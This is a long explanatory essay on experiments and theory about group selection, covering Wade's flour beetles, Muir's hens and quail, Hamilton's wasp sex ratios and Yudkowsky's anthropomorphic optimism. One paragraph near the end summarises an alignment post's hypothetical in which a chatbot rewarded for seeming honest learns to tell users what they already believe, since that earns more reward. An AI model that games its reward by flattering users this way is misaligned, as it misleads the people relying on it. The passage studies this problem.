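Selection in the high line was severe. A vial of 200 adults can supply twelve sets of 16, so four vials are enough to found all 48 of the next generation, and the other 44 die out. Each generation of groups also lasted only as long as a generation of beetles, which removed a usual handicap of group selection. Selection in the low line could not stay as strong. Once its vials held about 30 adults, each could supply only one set, so Wade would have needed nearly all the vials to found the next generation.

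### One parent vial for each new vial

Wade took all 16 founders of each new vial from a single parent vial. He could instead have mixed the beetles from the selected vials and drawn new groups from the mixture, much as the early models assumed. Goodnight, drawing on Wade's 1978 review, calls Wade's method a propagule pool and the mixing method a migrant pool.

Sixteen beetles carry 32 copies of each gene, so drawing 16 at random for each vial makes F_ST about 1/32, or 3%. If the experimenter mixes beetles from different vials before the next transfer, those differences disappear, and the new draw brings F_ST back to about 3%. If each vial descends from one parent vial, every draw adds to the differences from earlier draws, and after *t* transfers F_ST is about 1 − (31/32)<sup>*t*</sup>.

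| Transfers | F_ST with mixing | F_ST with a single parent vial |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 3% |
| 4 | 3% | 12% |
| 8 | 3% | 22% |

These figures are for a neutral gene in vials that keep separate lines of descent, as the control vials did. For a trait that reduces its carrier's fitness to spread, the benefit would have to be 32 times the loss with mixing, but only about four and a half times the loss after eight transfers without mixing. The figures fit the selected lines less well, because vials that share a recent parent vial resemble each other more than vials with separate lines of descent do.

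To check whether real differences had built up in the random-extinction line, Wade compared how much adult numbers varied among vials with the same parent vial and among vials with different parent vials. Extinction and refounding had turned a large part of the total variation into differences between families of vials that shared a parent. A vial's population size was thus partly inherited from its parent vial, even though population size is not a trait of any individual beetle.

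Inheritance of this sort can involve more than genes that each add a fixed amount to a beetle's traits. The number of beetles in a vial depends on how they treat one another, and a parent vial passes on beetles that have lived together. Goodnight showed in 1990 that whole communities of two species can also respond to selection. He kept *T. castaneum* with a related species, *T. confusum*, and selected communities for the population size or emigration rate of one of the two species. He selected to increase each of these four traits in some communities and to decrease it in others, and all four responded.

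He then separated the species in each community. When each species lived alone, the differences between the selected lines vanished. When he paired each selected species with an unselected strain of the other species, the differences in emigration returned but the differences in population size did not. The change in population size appeared only when the two selected strains lived together, so selecting individual beetles of either species could not have produced it.

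### What happened to the numbers

The lines diverged within three or four generations. *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor* (Goldsby, Knoester and colleagues, 2014) reports that after nine rounds of selection, the high line averaged 178 adults per vial and the low line averaged 20. The control line had fallen from over 200 adults to near 50.

Selection for large populations mostly kept them from shrinking, rather than making them larger. The line selected this way ended with more than three times as many adults as the control. The line selected for small populations ended with barely more adults per vial than the 16 that had founded each one.

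The control is the more surprising result. Its numbers fell by a factor of about four without anyone choosing vials with few beetles, and choosing such vials lowered numbers by a further factor of about two and a half. Most of the low line's decline, from more than 200 beetles to 20, would therefore have happened without Wade's criterion, which the low line alone could not show.

Wade attributed the control's decline to individual selection. Inbreeding may have contributed, since only 16 beetles founded each generation in every vial, and inbred animals are often less fertile. But inbreeding alone does not explain the changes in behaviour. Compared with beetles from the original stock, control adults had become more likely to eat pupae, and control females tended to lay fewer eggs when confined with other beetles. According to the textbook, both changes evolved because they benefit the individual.

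The second change, in which females laid fewer eggs when they detected a crowd, resembles what Wynne-Edwards had described, but it appeared in the line that had no group selection. If other beetles are likely to eat her eggs, a female may do better to hold them back, much as a bird may leave more descendants by laying a smaller clutch. In the high line, where Wade selected among groups, females laid more eggs when other beetles were present than control females did. Group selection had therefore weakened the behaviour that a follower of Wynne-Edwards would have taken as evidence of group selection.

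### Why it can pay to eat eggs

A control vial supplies 16 founders whether it holds 50 adults or 200, so a beetle's reproductive success depends on its offspring's share of the adults in the vial. A beetle can increase that share while the total number of adults falls.

Suppose eight females live in a vial and each would have 25 young survive to adulthood, making 200. One of them eats 40 eggs at random. On average five are her own, so she has 20 of the 160 remaining young, still one-eighth. But eggs contain protein, and if the meal lets her produce five more surviving young, she has 25 out of 165, or about 15% instead of 12.5%. If she can avoid eating her own eggs, her share also rises, even if the food doesn't help her produce more young. The vial ends up with dozens fewer adults, but more of its next founders will be her offspring.

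As an egg-eating beetle's descendants become common in a vial, their advantage over their neighbours shrinks because most of the neighbours eat eggs too, but the population stays small. The same problem arises in the haystack model, with aggressive mice instead of cannibalistic beetles.

In the high line, a vial depleted by cannibalism will probably not be among the few that supply founders, in which case even its most successful cannibal leaves no descendants. Adults in this line did become less cannibalistic than control adults. In the low line, individual selection favours cannibals and Wade's criterion favours their vials, so one would expect this line to be the most cannibalistic.

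*Natural Selection and Adaptation* reports that selection for small populations reinforced the tendencies seen in the control, and Goldsby and colleagues write that cannibalism rates were higher when smaller populations supplied the founders. Wade's own 1976 description is more complicated.

### The different routes to a small population

To find out why the lines differed, Wade measured nine traits in their beetles, including fecundity, development time, the sex ratio and several kinds of cannibalism. The high line did better than the control on every measured trait that should raise population size, except that its larvae still ate eggs.

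Wade called the result for the low line unexpected. Its vials held far fewer adults than the control vials, even though the line, on average, equalled or exceeded the control on every component of population size he measured. Its adults ate fewer eggs and larvae, on average, than control adults, and about as few as adults from the high line.

The vials selected for small populations differed significantly from one another in five of the nine traits. Some had higher rates of cannibalism than the control, while in others the beetles took longer to develop or laid fewer eggs. Wade concluded that selection had produced a varied response because "there are many ways to achieve low population size".

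Averages can hide this, as an invented example shows. Suppose the number of adults is the number of eggs, times the share of eggs that beetles don't eat, times the share of uneaten eggs that have become adults by day 37.

| Vial | Eggs | Share that escape being eaten | Share adult by day 37 | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical control | 200 | 50% | 50% | 50 |
| Low vial with few eggs | 60 | 70% | 70% | 29 |
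| Low vial with cannibals | 280 | 15% | 70% | 29 |
| Low vial with slow growth | 280 | 70% | 15% | 29 |
| Average of the low vials | 207 | 52% | 52% | 29 |

The low vials are slightly better than the control on every average, yet each has a much smaller population. One poor trait is enough to keep a population small, whereas a large population needs every trait to be adequate, which may be why the high line changed more consistently. The design may also have encouraged variety in the low line. Vials with small populations supply few sets of founders, so the low line had to draw on more parent vials than the high line did, and more separate lines of descent could survive in it.

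The slow-growing vials show how closely the response followed the rule. Wade counted only adults, so beetles that were still larvae or pupae on day 37 did not add to the total. A vial could therefore hold many healthy young and still qualify as small if they developed slowly. Only adults became founders, so slow development put a beetle at a disadvantage, and selection among vials was probably working against individual selection on development speed.

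The routes also overlap. *Directional versus Stabilizing Selection for Developmental Time in Natural and Laboratory Populations* reports that in dense cultures of same-aged flour beetles, larvae eat the helpless pupae that form early. Beetles that pupate later are safer because many of the larvae have stopped feeding by then, so cannibalism can favour slower development, as long as the beetle still matures in time to be counted. *Tribolium beetles as a model system in evolution and ecology* likewise attributes changes in development time and pupal weight in early experiments to variation in productivity and cannibalism.

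Differences like these can last. In *Physiological Bases of Genetic Differences in Cannibalism Behavior*, Giray, Luyten and colleagues (2001) studied inbred strains of *T. confusum* with high and low rates of cannibalism, which had stayed different for more than two decades without artificial selection. Individual selection can change little in a strain that has lost most of its genetic variation, even when eating eggs would benefit the individual. Wade's beetles were far less inbred after nine rounds, but a smaller loss of variation would have helped neighbouring vials to keep different habits in the same way.

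### Correcting the popular account

In *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism*, Yudkowsky reports that the adult beetles in Wade's experiment evolved to eat eggs and larvae, "especially female larvae". He writes that selection for small populations would "of course" not produce individuals that restrain their own breeding, and uses the case to argue that biologists had let their sense of beauty guide their predictions.

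This is partly right, because Wade did select for small numbers of adults, and one result was more cannibalism than in the control. A biologist who expected the beetles only to limit their breeding would have been wrong.

But cannibalism was one of several outcomes, and on average the low line's adults were no more likely to eat eggs and larvae than the control line's. The beetles were already cannibalistic before the experiment began. Cannibalism also increased in the control line, where Wade did not select for population size, so it was not unique to selection for small populations.

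The claim about breeding is also too strong, because females in some of the low vials laid fewer eggs than control females, which Yudkowsky rules out. This may or may not have been reproductive restraint. If females who laid less left fewer surviving young than they could have among their neighbours, and their vial was chosen as a parent for that reason, then Wade had bred restraint by group selection. If other beetles would have eaten the extra eggs, the females gave up nothing by not laying them. We can't tell which happened from an average for each vial.

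The detail about female larvae appears to be a mistake. Wade's 1976 description of the low line doesn't mention it. Wade measured the sex ratio of pupae that survived adult cannibalism and found no significant variation between vials, though the ratio should have varied if the adults in some low vials had preferred to eat females. Eating females would be an efficient way to hold a population down, so the detail may have begun as a guess about what selection should have favoured.

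Sinervo (1997) errs in the opposite direction in *Levels of Selection*, a set of university course notes. He writes that Wade raised beetles at high and low density, chose the groups that maintained a high output, and was therefore selecting for "self-limiting" beetles. On this account, Wade successfully bred the self-limitation that Wynne-Edwards had hypothesized. But high and low were the directions of Wade's selection, not the densities at which he raised the beetles, and he did not select for self-limitation in either direction.

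A reader of Yudkowsky's essay raised a better objection in a comment titled *Are we really still beating up on group selectionism here, Eliezer?* The reader argued that cannibalism still keeps the population low, and that a low population will not exhaust its prey, so the beetles prove group selection right. The experiment does show that selection among groups can quickly change a group trait, even against strong individual selection in the high line. Indiana University's *IU biologist’s landmark research expands understanding of evolution and natural selection* (2026) fairly presents it as early evidence that selection on groups is real and measurable. But Yudkowsky does not deny that such selection can occur. Wade made it stronger than it may be in nature, and even then his low line produced a mixture of responses.

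### How far the result reaches

The flour beetle *T. castaneum* already ate its own eggs and pupae, so selection could act on existing variation in cannibalism. In a species that never eats its young, selection for small populations would have had to reduce numbers some other way, perhaps through slower growth or lower fecundity. The experiment therefore gives no reason to expect cannibalism in every species selected for small populations.

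*Population differentiation and the correlation among traits at the population level* reports significant genetic variation for population size in both *T. castaneum* and *T. confusum*. *Experimental evolution in Heterandria formosa, a livebearing fish* describes the same kind of selection in a fish, for larger populations in some lines and smaller ones in others, but neither set of lines had responded after six rounds. Selection among groups had no effect to accumulate because large and small populations did not produce populations like themselves. The paper concludes that group selection through extinction may work only where populations are very small or migration is very low.

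The fish experiment is a useful check on the impression the published record gives. Goodnight's 2005 review lists twelve entries for laboratory work on group selection, all with a significant response, but eight involve *T. castaneum* and the fish experiment is not included. The 2026 review by Marín and colleagues, including Wade, found many more positive studies. According to Indiana University, they caution that experiments with no group-level effect have probably gone unpublished.

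Wade's experiment also had only one high line and one low line. The 48 vials in a line came to share ancestors, so they were not 48 independent trials of selection for small size. Goodnight's table lists replicated selection lines as a special feature of a later study, from 1982, that selected beetles for emigration rate. Chance can't plausibly explain a gap as large as 178 against 20, but a second low line might well have contained a different mixture of cannibals, slow developers and poor layers.

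The selection criterion was the least natural part of the experiment. In Wynne-Edwards's theory, small numbers helped a group because food was scarce, but Wade's beetles got fresh flour every 37 days. Wade kept a vial because it had few adults, and he would have kept it even if those adults had wasted most of their food. A more direct test of Wynne-Edwards's mechanism would have to let the flour run out and allow only the vials with living beetles to found new ones.

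## Other tests: hens, phages, moths and sex ratios

In 2006 Benjamin Kerr and colleagues published a similar experiment with viruses instead of beetles. Viruses that multiplied too fast could use up their bacteria, and more restrained viruses evolved, but only where the viruses could not travel far. Other researchers have made predictions about moths, hens, quail and wasps, with mixed success. Most of the predictions that held up started by working out which individuals would leave descendants and where those descendants would live.

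### Restraint in viruses and moths

Kerr's team used T4, a phage (a virus that infects bacteria) that multiplies inside *E. coli* and bursts it. They spread bacteria and phages over a large network of small cultures and moved samples between them. Two types of phage evolved: "rapacious" phages, which won when both types competed for the same bacteria, and "prudent" phages, which were more productive when they had a culture to themselves. Rapacious phages took over when samples could go anywhere in the network, but prudent phages came to dominate when samples could go only to nearby cultures.

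This is reproductive restraint in the strict sense, because a prudent phage leaves fewer offspring than a rapacious one in the same culture. By Maynard Smith's 1976 measure, the outcome depends on how many prudent cultures each rapacious culture takes over before it collapses. A rapacious phage that can travel anywhere keeps reaching new prudent cultures, but one confined to its neighbourhood is soon surrounded by cultures that other rapacious phages have already stripped. Kerr's team did not select cultures for low numbers or any other trait, so their experiment is a fairer test of Wynne-Edwards's mechanism than Wade's beetle experiment was. The result also gives a reason to doubt the mechanism in starlings, which can fly between roosts.

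*Experimental evidence that local interactions select against selfish behaviour* (Boots, Childs and colleagues, 2021) tested a related prediction on the Indian meal moth, whose larvae eat one another. The larvae live inside their food, and stiffer food keeps them closer to where they hatched. Moths lay their eggs in clutches, so a larva that stays close meets many of its siblings. Theorists had predicted that cannibalism would decline when larvae moved less, because a larva that eats a sibling destroys copies of its own genes.

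The team varied the amount of glycerol in a cereal mixture to make five foods of different stiffness, and kept three populations on each for about ten generations. Larvae in the stiffer foods moved less than half as far as larvae in the softer ones. The team then raised two generations from every population on the same standard food. They put together 25 pairs of larvae from each population and checked after four hours whether one had eaten the other. Cannibalism was less common in populations from stiffer food (p = 0.011).

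The evidence is weaker than that p-value suggests. Leaving out any one of the five foods makes the trend statistically insignificant, though its slope stays about the same. The test also appears to treat each pair of larvae as separate evidence, although only 15 populations evolved. Still, the prediction could easily have failed. Some early models had found that keeping relatives together makes no difference to altruism, because the relatives also compete with each other, which exactly cancels the benefit of helping them. Cannibalism should decline only if a population has some room to grow locally, for example into empty space.

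### Smaller clutches without a sacrifice

*Experimental evolution of a more restrained clutch size* (Rebar, Halliwell and colleagues, 2022) uses "restrained" in a different sense. Burying beetles raise their larvae on the corpse of a mouse or small bird. A female lays more eggs than the corpse can support, and the parents then eat the surplus larvae, sometimes half of those newly hatched. The researchers let parents stay with their brood in two populations and removed them before the eggs hatched in two others. They predicted that females would evolve to lay fewer eggs in the populations where no parents remained to eat the surplus.

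After 20 generations the females did lay fewer eggs, but only on small corpses. On larger ones they laid about as many as females from the other populations. More of their eggs hatched when the corpse was small, which the team had also predicted. If parents never cull a brood, each egg matters more, so selection acts more strongly against eggs that fail.

Larvae in a crowded brood grow into small adults that lay fewer eggs, so a smaller clutch can leave more descendants, as in Lack's theory of birds. These females therefore gave up nothing for their neighbours. Still, the direction of the change was not obvious beforehand. When the team removed parents from ordinary broods in generation 13, females with larger clutches still had more surviving larvae, although each larva weighed less. The forecast depended on the loss in weight mattering more than the gain in numbers, which it evidently did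 on small corpses.

### What Muir did with hens

William Muir, an animal breeder at Purdue University in Indiana, had a commercial problem. Hens that share a cage peck each other, sometimes to death, and egg producers trim their beaks to limit the damage. In 1982 Muir began to select White Leghorns by the cage. Each cage held the daughters of one father, and Muir kept or rejected the whole family according to how the cage performed. Muir (1996), in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, gives these annual figures for the selected line:

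| | Generation 2 | Generation 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Hens that died | 68% | 8.8% |
| Average days survived | 169 | 348 |
| Eggs per hen per day | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Eggs per hen housed | 91 | 237 |

The last row includes the hens that died, so it is roughly the product of the two rows above it. Longer survival alone would have raised it to about 181, and faster laying alone to only about 115. Most of the extra eggs therefore came from better survival, and most of the improvement in survival had come by the third generation. Muir also kept an unselected control line in one-bird cages, where 9.1% died in generation 6, about the same death rate as among the selected hens in shared cages.

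Muir had expected the hens to respond, and only the speed of the response surprised him. In an interview with D. S. Wilson, *When the Strong Outbreed the Weak* (ProSocial World, 2016), he said that as a doctoral student he had selected flour beetles for surviving in groups on little food. The beetles evolved to grow fast, pupate first and eat the pupae of slower beetles. Other breeders laughed at the idea of selecting hens by the group, because they had heard that experts had debunked group selection.

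### The line that Muir probably never bred

Many people know this experiment from Wilson, whose account for ProSocial World describes a second line that Muir bred from the most productive hen in each cage. Wilson writes that after six generations these hens were attacking and killing each other, and egg production had fallen. The introduction to the 2016 interview repeats the story, with nine hens to a cage and a photograph of three survivors. *Down with the Pecking Order*, in Muir's university magazine, *Purdue Alumnus*, gives a similar version.

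The abstract of Muir's 1996 paper mentions only the line selected by cage and the unselected control. A later review, *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects*, describes the same two lines. In a companion paper on the birds' behaviour, also called *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, Craig and Muir (1996) compared the selected line, the control line it came from and a commercial strain.

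The violent hens were probably the commercial ones. The Christian Science Monitor's *Kinder, Gentler Hens For the '90s* quotes Muir on a trial with 12 birds to a cage and untrimmed beaks, in which 40% of the commercial birds and 4% of Muir's died within about 30 weeks. In the 2016 interview, Muir recalls that the company whose birds he had used was outraged. He also explains that nobody could tell which hen in a shared cage had laid which egg, so it would have been hard to breed from the best layer in each cage. The story may have changed through relabelling. In a set of lecture slides, *Genetic improvement of socially affected traits*, a graph of deaths among Muir's hens has two sets of labels, and the birds marked "Commercial" in one set are "Individual selected" in the other.

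In *Multilevel selection with kin and non-kin groups, experimental results with Japanese quail*, Muir, Bijma and Schinckel (2013) write instead that the hen experiments compared individual and group selection from the same base population, and that individual selection made survival worse. This account deserves some weight, but it is hard to reconcile with the descriptions from the 1990s, which agree with one another. Muir probably did not breed a line by selecting individual hens in the hen experiment.

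The commercial hens still suggest that birds bred for their individual records can be dangerous to cage-mates. They don't show that egg production fell generation after generation as a breeder picked the best layers, which is the part of the story people often repeat. Wilson also argues that kinship cannot explain the result, because the hens lived among sisters in both lines. Without the second line, no data support that argument. Muir's cages were families, so selecting a cage also meant selecting a family.

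### Why the best layers can make a worse flock

The outcome in Wilson's version is possible in theory. In 1967 the geneticist Bruce Griffing worked out how selection acts when individuals affect each other's performance. Let *D* be the effect of a hen's genes on her own laying, and *S* their effect on the laying of each cage-mate. In a cage of *n* hens, the number of eggs one hen lays depends on her own *D*, the *S* of each of her *n* − 1 cage-mates, and chance.

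A hen passes on her genes for both effects. If every hen in a cage carries the same genes, each gets *D* once from her own and *S* from each of her *n* − 1 cage-mates. What the breeder should want is therefore a high value of

*T = D + (n − 1)S*

But a hen's own egg count doesn't include what she does to her neighbours. If a breeder chooses hens by their own counts, and cage-mates are unrelated, the change in the flock's average is proportional to the covariance between that count and *T*:

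*variance of D + (n − 1) × covariance of D and S*

Suppose that the variance of *D* is 1 and the covariance is −0.2, so good layers tend to harm their cage-mates, perhaps by keeping them from the food. In cages of nine, the sum is 1 + 8(−0.2) = −0.6, so the average falls even though the breeder always chooses the best layers. With the same birds in cages of four, the sum would be +0.4, and in cages of six it would be zero.

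Testing each hen alone does not help. Her record then reflects *D* without her neighbours' influence, but its covariance with *T* is still −0.6 if her daughters will live in cages of nine. According to Muir, commercial breeders moved to one-bird test cages to record each hen's eggs, and then made little progress. Picking the best hen within each cage, as in Wilson's story, would be worse. A hen that suppresses her cage-mates' laying lowers their counts but not her own, so she looks better by comparison.

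Selecting whole cages avoids the problem because a cage's total is the sum of its hens' values of *T*, plus chance. When the hens are unrelated, the covariance between a cage's total and a hen's *T* equals the variance of *T*, so it can't be negative. Muir says in the interview that group selection with randomly formed groups doesn't work very well, but doesn't make things worse. Engineers who train several agents together face a similar choice between rewarding each agent and rewarding the group.

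### Quail and the measured values

Muir's quail experiment included the controlled comparison that the hen experiment lacked. According to *Genetic improvement of socially affected traits*, he selected one line on the estimated effect of each bird's genes on its own weight at six weeks. He selected another on an estimate of *T*, which also counted the genes' effect on cage-mates. After 25 hatches, mortality was 23.8% in the first line and 3.4% in the second.

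Muir and colleagues then tested how the relatedness of cagemates affects the response to selection. They kept quail in cages of 16 and selected for weight at 43 days, counting dead birds as weighing zero. In one line, all the birds in a cage had the same father, while in the other, no two did. Weight rose by 1.30 grams per round of selection in the family cages and by 0.13 grams in the mixed ones, and neither rate differed significantly from what the theory predicted.

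Their estimates allow a rough check. The variance of *D* was 24.6, the covariance of *D* and *S* was −1.2 and the variance of *S* was 1.04. For mixed cages, Griffing's sum is 24.6 + 15(−1.2) = 6.6, about a quarter of what it would be if the birds ignored each other. If cage-mates have relatedness *r*, the sum gains another term:

*r × [(n − 1) × covariance of D and S + (n − 1)² × variance of S]*

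Birds with the same father and different mothers have an *r* of one quarter, so the extra term is 0.25 × (−18 + 234) = 54, and the total is 60.6. That is about nine times the figure for mixed cages, close to the tenfold difference in the experiment. The match is partly luck, since the calculation ignores how the experimenters combined information from relatives and the greater variation in weight in family cages. The figure is higher for family cages because a bird among gentle half-sisters grows well partly thanks to genes that it is likely to carry itself, so its own weight is a better guide to its effect on others.

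In the first generations of the hen experiment, the flock improved by more than the selected parents had exceeded the average. Muir's audiences refused to believe this, and textbook theory rules it out because it assumes that a bird's genes affect only the bird itself. The quail figures explain how it can happen. The variance of *T* is about 223, while the variance of weight among birds in mixed cages is only about 165, so selection had more heritable variation to act on than the birds' weights showed.

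### Wasps that did not respond

Dimond's parasitic wasps showed no detectable response to group selection, though he had good reasons to expect one. He founded each new set of vials from a single parent vial, as Wade had done, and kept only the best of five vials in each round. After five rounds, the average score of vials with five females had gone from 20.7 to 19.1. Females he kept and selected singly improved from 132 to 189.

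The females from the group-selected vials did improve when he moved each of them to a vial of her own, from 131 to 160. Selection had apparently made them more productive, but being with other females cancelled the gain. Dimond suggests that they interfered with each other, or laid fewer eggs because they avoid hosts that another female has used. His evidence includes a roughly sixfold difference in score between females alone and females in groups, but most of that difference comes from how he calculated the score. He divided the number of wasps by the total mass of the hosts and then again by the number of hosts parasitized, and the group vials held five times as many hosts. His comparisons over time between vials of the same kind don't have this problem.

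Other experiments have also had inconsistent results. Dimond cites a study of parasitic nematodes in which only one of three populations responded to group selection, though all three came from the same stock.

Dimond also predicted that the group-selected wasps would produce a larger share of males, and they did (p = 0.02). The change appeared in only one of the four combinations of selection and housing he tested, so it could be chance. But he based the prediction on research into wasp sex ratios, which researchers have forecast much better than population size.

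### Hamilton's sex ratios

Most animals have about as many sons as daughters. The usual explanation, which the British geneticist R. A. Fisher made famous, is that every individual has one father and one mother. If males are rare, the average male has more offspring than the average female, so mothers who produce sons have more grandchildren, until the numbers even out. This assumes that sons compete for mates with males from the whole population. In 1967 Hamilton pointed out that in many small wasps and mites, sons compete mostly with their own brothers.

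Suppose that *n* mated females lay equal numbers of eggs in one place, such as a fly pupa or a fig. Their offspring mate there, the sons die, and the mated daughters leave to find new places. Let one mother make a share *s* of her eggs sons, while the others make a share *m*. If we count grandchildren in units of one mother's eggs, she gets 1 − *s* through her daughters. Through her sons she gets their share of all the matings:

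*s / [s + (n − 1)m] × [(1 − s) + (n − 1)(1 − m)]*

Now start from *s* = *m* and let her turn a few daughters into sons. For each unit of change, she loses 1 through the missing daughters and another 1/*n* because her sons have fewer females to mate with. She gains (*n* − 1)(1 − *m*)/(*nm*) because her sons take a larger share of the matings. Selection stops favouring change in either direction when the gain equals the loss:

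*(n − 1)(1 − m)/(nm) = 1 + 1/n*

Solving for *m* gives (*n* − 1)/2*n*. For wasps, the best share of sons is a little lower, because males hatch from unfertilized eggs, so inbreeding makes a mother more closely related to her daughters than to her sons.

| Mothers sharing a site | Sons, basic formula | Sons, corrected for wasps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Just enough to fertilize the daughters | The same |
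| 2 | 25% | 21% |
| 5 | 40% | 38% |
| 10 | 45% | 44% |
| Very many | 50% | 50% |

Field studies support the pattern. In the 1980s Edward Allen Herre counted wasps from figs in Panama and found that the share of sons rose with the number of mothers in the fig. The adjustment was most precise in species where the number of mothers per fig often varied. In *Nasonia*, the wasp that Dimond studied, two or three females typically share a site in the wild. He cites evidence that they set their sex ratio mainly by how many eggs a host already contains, and less by the presence of other females. Different strains inherit different tendencies to adjust. The theory has predicted the direction of the effect better than the exact percentages, as one would expect if wasps have only rough cues to the number of mothers.

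Hamilton's result later became evidence for group selection. In 1966 Williams had argued that selection among groups should favour an excess of daughters, because daughters limit how fast a group can grow, and he took the usual even ratios as evidence that group selection was weak. Hamilton's wasps had that excess. In 1981 the ecologist Robert Colwell argued that group selection was part of the explanation, and an example with two mothers who lay 20 eggs each shows why. In this example, a type A mother has 5 sons and a type B mother has 10.

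| Mothers at the site | Grandchildren of each A | Grandchildren of each B |
|---|---|---|
| Two A | 30 | |
| One A and one B | 23.3 | 26.7 |
| Two B | | 20 |

At a mixed site B does better than A, so selection within the site favours more sons. But sites with two A mothers send out the most mated daughters. In a population of A mothers, a rare B mother gets 26.7 grandchildren while the typical A mother gets 30, so B cannot spread. Type A is weakly altruistic in Wilson's sense, because an A mother does worse than a B mother at the same site, but an A mother who shares a site with another A would have fewer grandchildren if she switched to B. These numbers are the same whether biologists call the process group selection or competition between brothers.

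### What the forecasters had to know

Wynne-Edwards began with an outcome that would be good for a population and looked for behaviour that might produce it, whereas Hamilton began with a mother's options and counted her grandchildren under each. He had to know who competes with whom, when offspring disperse and how many daughters a mother gives up to produce a son. The moth and quail forecasts relied on similar knowledge, which for the quail came from measuring how birds affected each other's weight.

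These forecasts were also easier to make because the researchers had chosen the trait beforehand, whether it was the share of sons, the rate of cannibalism or body weight, and only had to predict whether it would rise or fall, or by how much. Griffing's formula can predict that a flock will lay more eggs without predicting whether the hens will peck less, eat faster or avoid each other.

Muir describes a pig-breeding company, Newsham Hybrids, that used group selection and saw its animals' welfare improve very quickly. New owners later got rid of those lines because the pigs did badly in fights when mixed with pigs that had not been selected by group. The peaceful pigs had done well in pens of their own kind, where there was little selection for the ability to stand up to aggressive strangers.

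## Why restraint seemed the natural outcome

Capable biologists expected restraint even though selection rarely favours it. Yudkowsky argues in *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism* and *Anthropomorphic Optimism* (2008) that they thought of a solution people would like and then found reasons why natural selection would produce it. This probably partly explains their expectation, but they also had field data and a long scientific tradition to support their view, and it is easy to overestimate how predictable the beetle result was.

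### From a preferred solution to a prediction

In the first essay's thought experiment, someone builds a toy ecology for fun. The foxes eat all the rabbits and then starve. The annoyed builder thinks the obvious fix is to limit how fast the foxes breed.

*Anthropomorphic Optimism* puts people in the foxes' place. A tribe expects to run short of food, and somebody proposes that each couple have only one child until the shortage is over. Nobody proposes that everyone have as many children as possible and then hunt down and eat each other's. From this example Yudkowsky argues as follows:

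1. A real problem has far more possible solutions than anyone can examine. A brain therefore proposes only a few, which already rank high by its owner's preferences. Nobody facing a famine spends time rejecting the idea of hopping everywhere on one leg.
2. The ranking depends on who or what is doing the search. Eating the neighbours' children ranks near the bottom for a person, but alleles for doing so could quickly replace alleles for holding back.
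3. Natural selection doesn't try options in a human order either. A mutation towards cannibalism seems about as simple as one towards restraint, so restraint has no head start.
4. People who ask themselves what natural selection will produce, and take the first good idea that comes to mind, are therefore consulting the wrong list.
5. They then defend the answer. Few people would argue outright that evolution will do something because they would have done it that way. They look for a reason why evolution, by its own standard, should arrive at the same place, and group selection supplied one.

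Yudkowsky calls this anthropomorphic optimism, which means ranking possible outcomes by one's own preferences and then predicting one near the top. The biologists made their main mistake when they singled out restraint as the possibility worth arguing about, so their later arguments could not fix the prediction.

The essay also proposes an origin for the fifth step. We descend from people who won arguments in their tribe, and we argue best for what we honestly believe, so we readily believe that our favourite policy serves everybody's goals. This is the most speculative part of the explanation. One reader objected that most people detect lies at about chance, in which case honest belief may give a speaker little advantage. The rest of the explanation doesn't depend on this origin, since people may rationalize for other reasons.

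Another reader pointed out that humans short of resources have often chosen ugly solutions, such as enslaving their neighbours and preventing them from having children. Yudkowsky replied that some people might well think of cannibalism, but that it "did not in fact occur to the group selectionists". This reply narrows the theory to a claim about what a few twentieth-century biologists had in mind, which historical evidence can confirm or refute.

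*What Values May an AI Learn?* (2026), a post in the series "Advanced Intro to AI Alignment", applies the argument to gradient descent, the procedure that trains a neural network through many small adjustments. Suppose people reward a chatbot for answers that look honest, hoping it will learn to say what it believes. It could instead learn to say what the user believes, which is about as simple and earns more reward, because users sometimes mark true answers as wrong and accept some false ones. Honesty seemed the natural thing to learn because the designers wanted it. The example assumes a simplified system whose values start from scratch, and the post grants that current language models seem to have inherited a human-like search order from human text.

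### What experiments on purpose-based thinking show

Psychologists call an explanation teleological if it accounts for something by its purpose, such as that alarm clocks beep in order to wake people up. Some teleological explanations are false, such as that the Earth has a moon in order to control the tides. Yudkowsky's theory is more plausible if even scientists mistakenly give explanations like this.

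Kelemen, Rottman and Seston (2013), in *Professional physical scientists display tenacious teleological tendencies*, asked physical scientists at top-ranked American universities to judge such statements true or false. Some had unlimited time and others had 3.2 seconds per statement. The hurried scientists accepted more unwarranted purposes than the unhurried ones, and the same was true of undergraduates and of members of the public similar in age to the scientists. The scientists accepted fewer overall than either group, but in a second study they did no better than humanities scholars, so their advantage probably came from long education rather than from training in science.

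Roberts, Handley and Polito (2022), in *Does speeded decision-making reveal tacit teleological tendencies?*, report that time pressure changed the scientists' answers by 14 percentage points on the unwarranted purposes and by 3 points on control statements. The figures were 14 and 6 for a sample of Chinese adults, whom Rottman (2017) tested to see whether the bias appears under very different religious and philosophical traditions.

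Roberts and colleagues doubt that this reveals a hidden belief in purposes. They repeated the procedure with 273 people online and looked separately at control statements that are plainly false, such as "Houses have doorbells in order to make dogs bark".

| Share of statements accepted | No time limit | 3.2 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Unwarranted purposes in nature | 38% | 55% |
| Plainly false statements | 5% | 14% |

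The odds of acceptance doubled for the unwarranted purposes and tripled for the plainly false statements. Perhaps hurried people accept more false statements of every kind. In percentage points, however, acceptance rose about twice as much for the unwarranted purposes as for the plainly false statements, so the answer depends on the scale used.

Two of their other observations don't depend on the scale. The usual rules for discarding careless or slow participants removed 62 of the 162 hurried people but only 11 of the 111 who had no time limit, so the groups were no longer comparable. And people without a time limit took about 4.4 seconds either to accept or to reject an unwarranted purpose. If belief in purposes were a default that people have to suppress, rejection should have taken longer.

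*Means to an end* (2025) replicated the effect of hurry itself. It also found that people accepted fewer purpose-based explanations after doing an exercise about them, apparently because the exercise prompted them to argue against such explanations. If so, people can learn to resist the habit. Yudkowsky recommends evolutionary biology as training for this.

But Wynne-Edwards had years to think rather than 3.2 seconds. Purpose-based explanations are also often correct in biology. Birds have wings in order to fly, in the sense that flying helped their ancestors leave offspring and so kept wings in the population. *Students' "teleological misconceptions" in evolution education* attributes students' mistakes to the design stance, the habit of treating an organism as if somebody had made it for a use. Wynne-Edwards did not do this, at least not openly, because he named a process of selection that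 was supposed to produce restraint.

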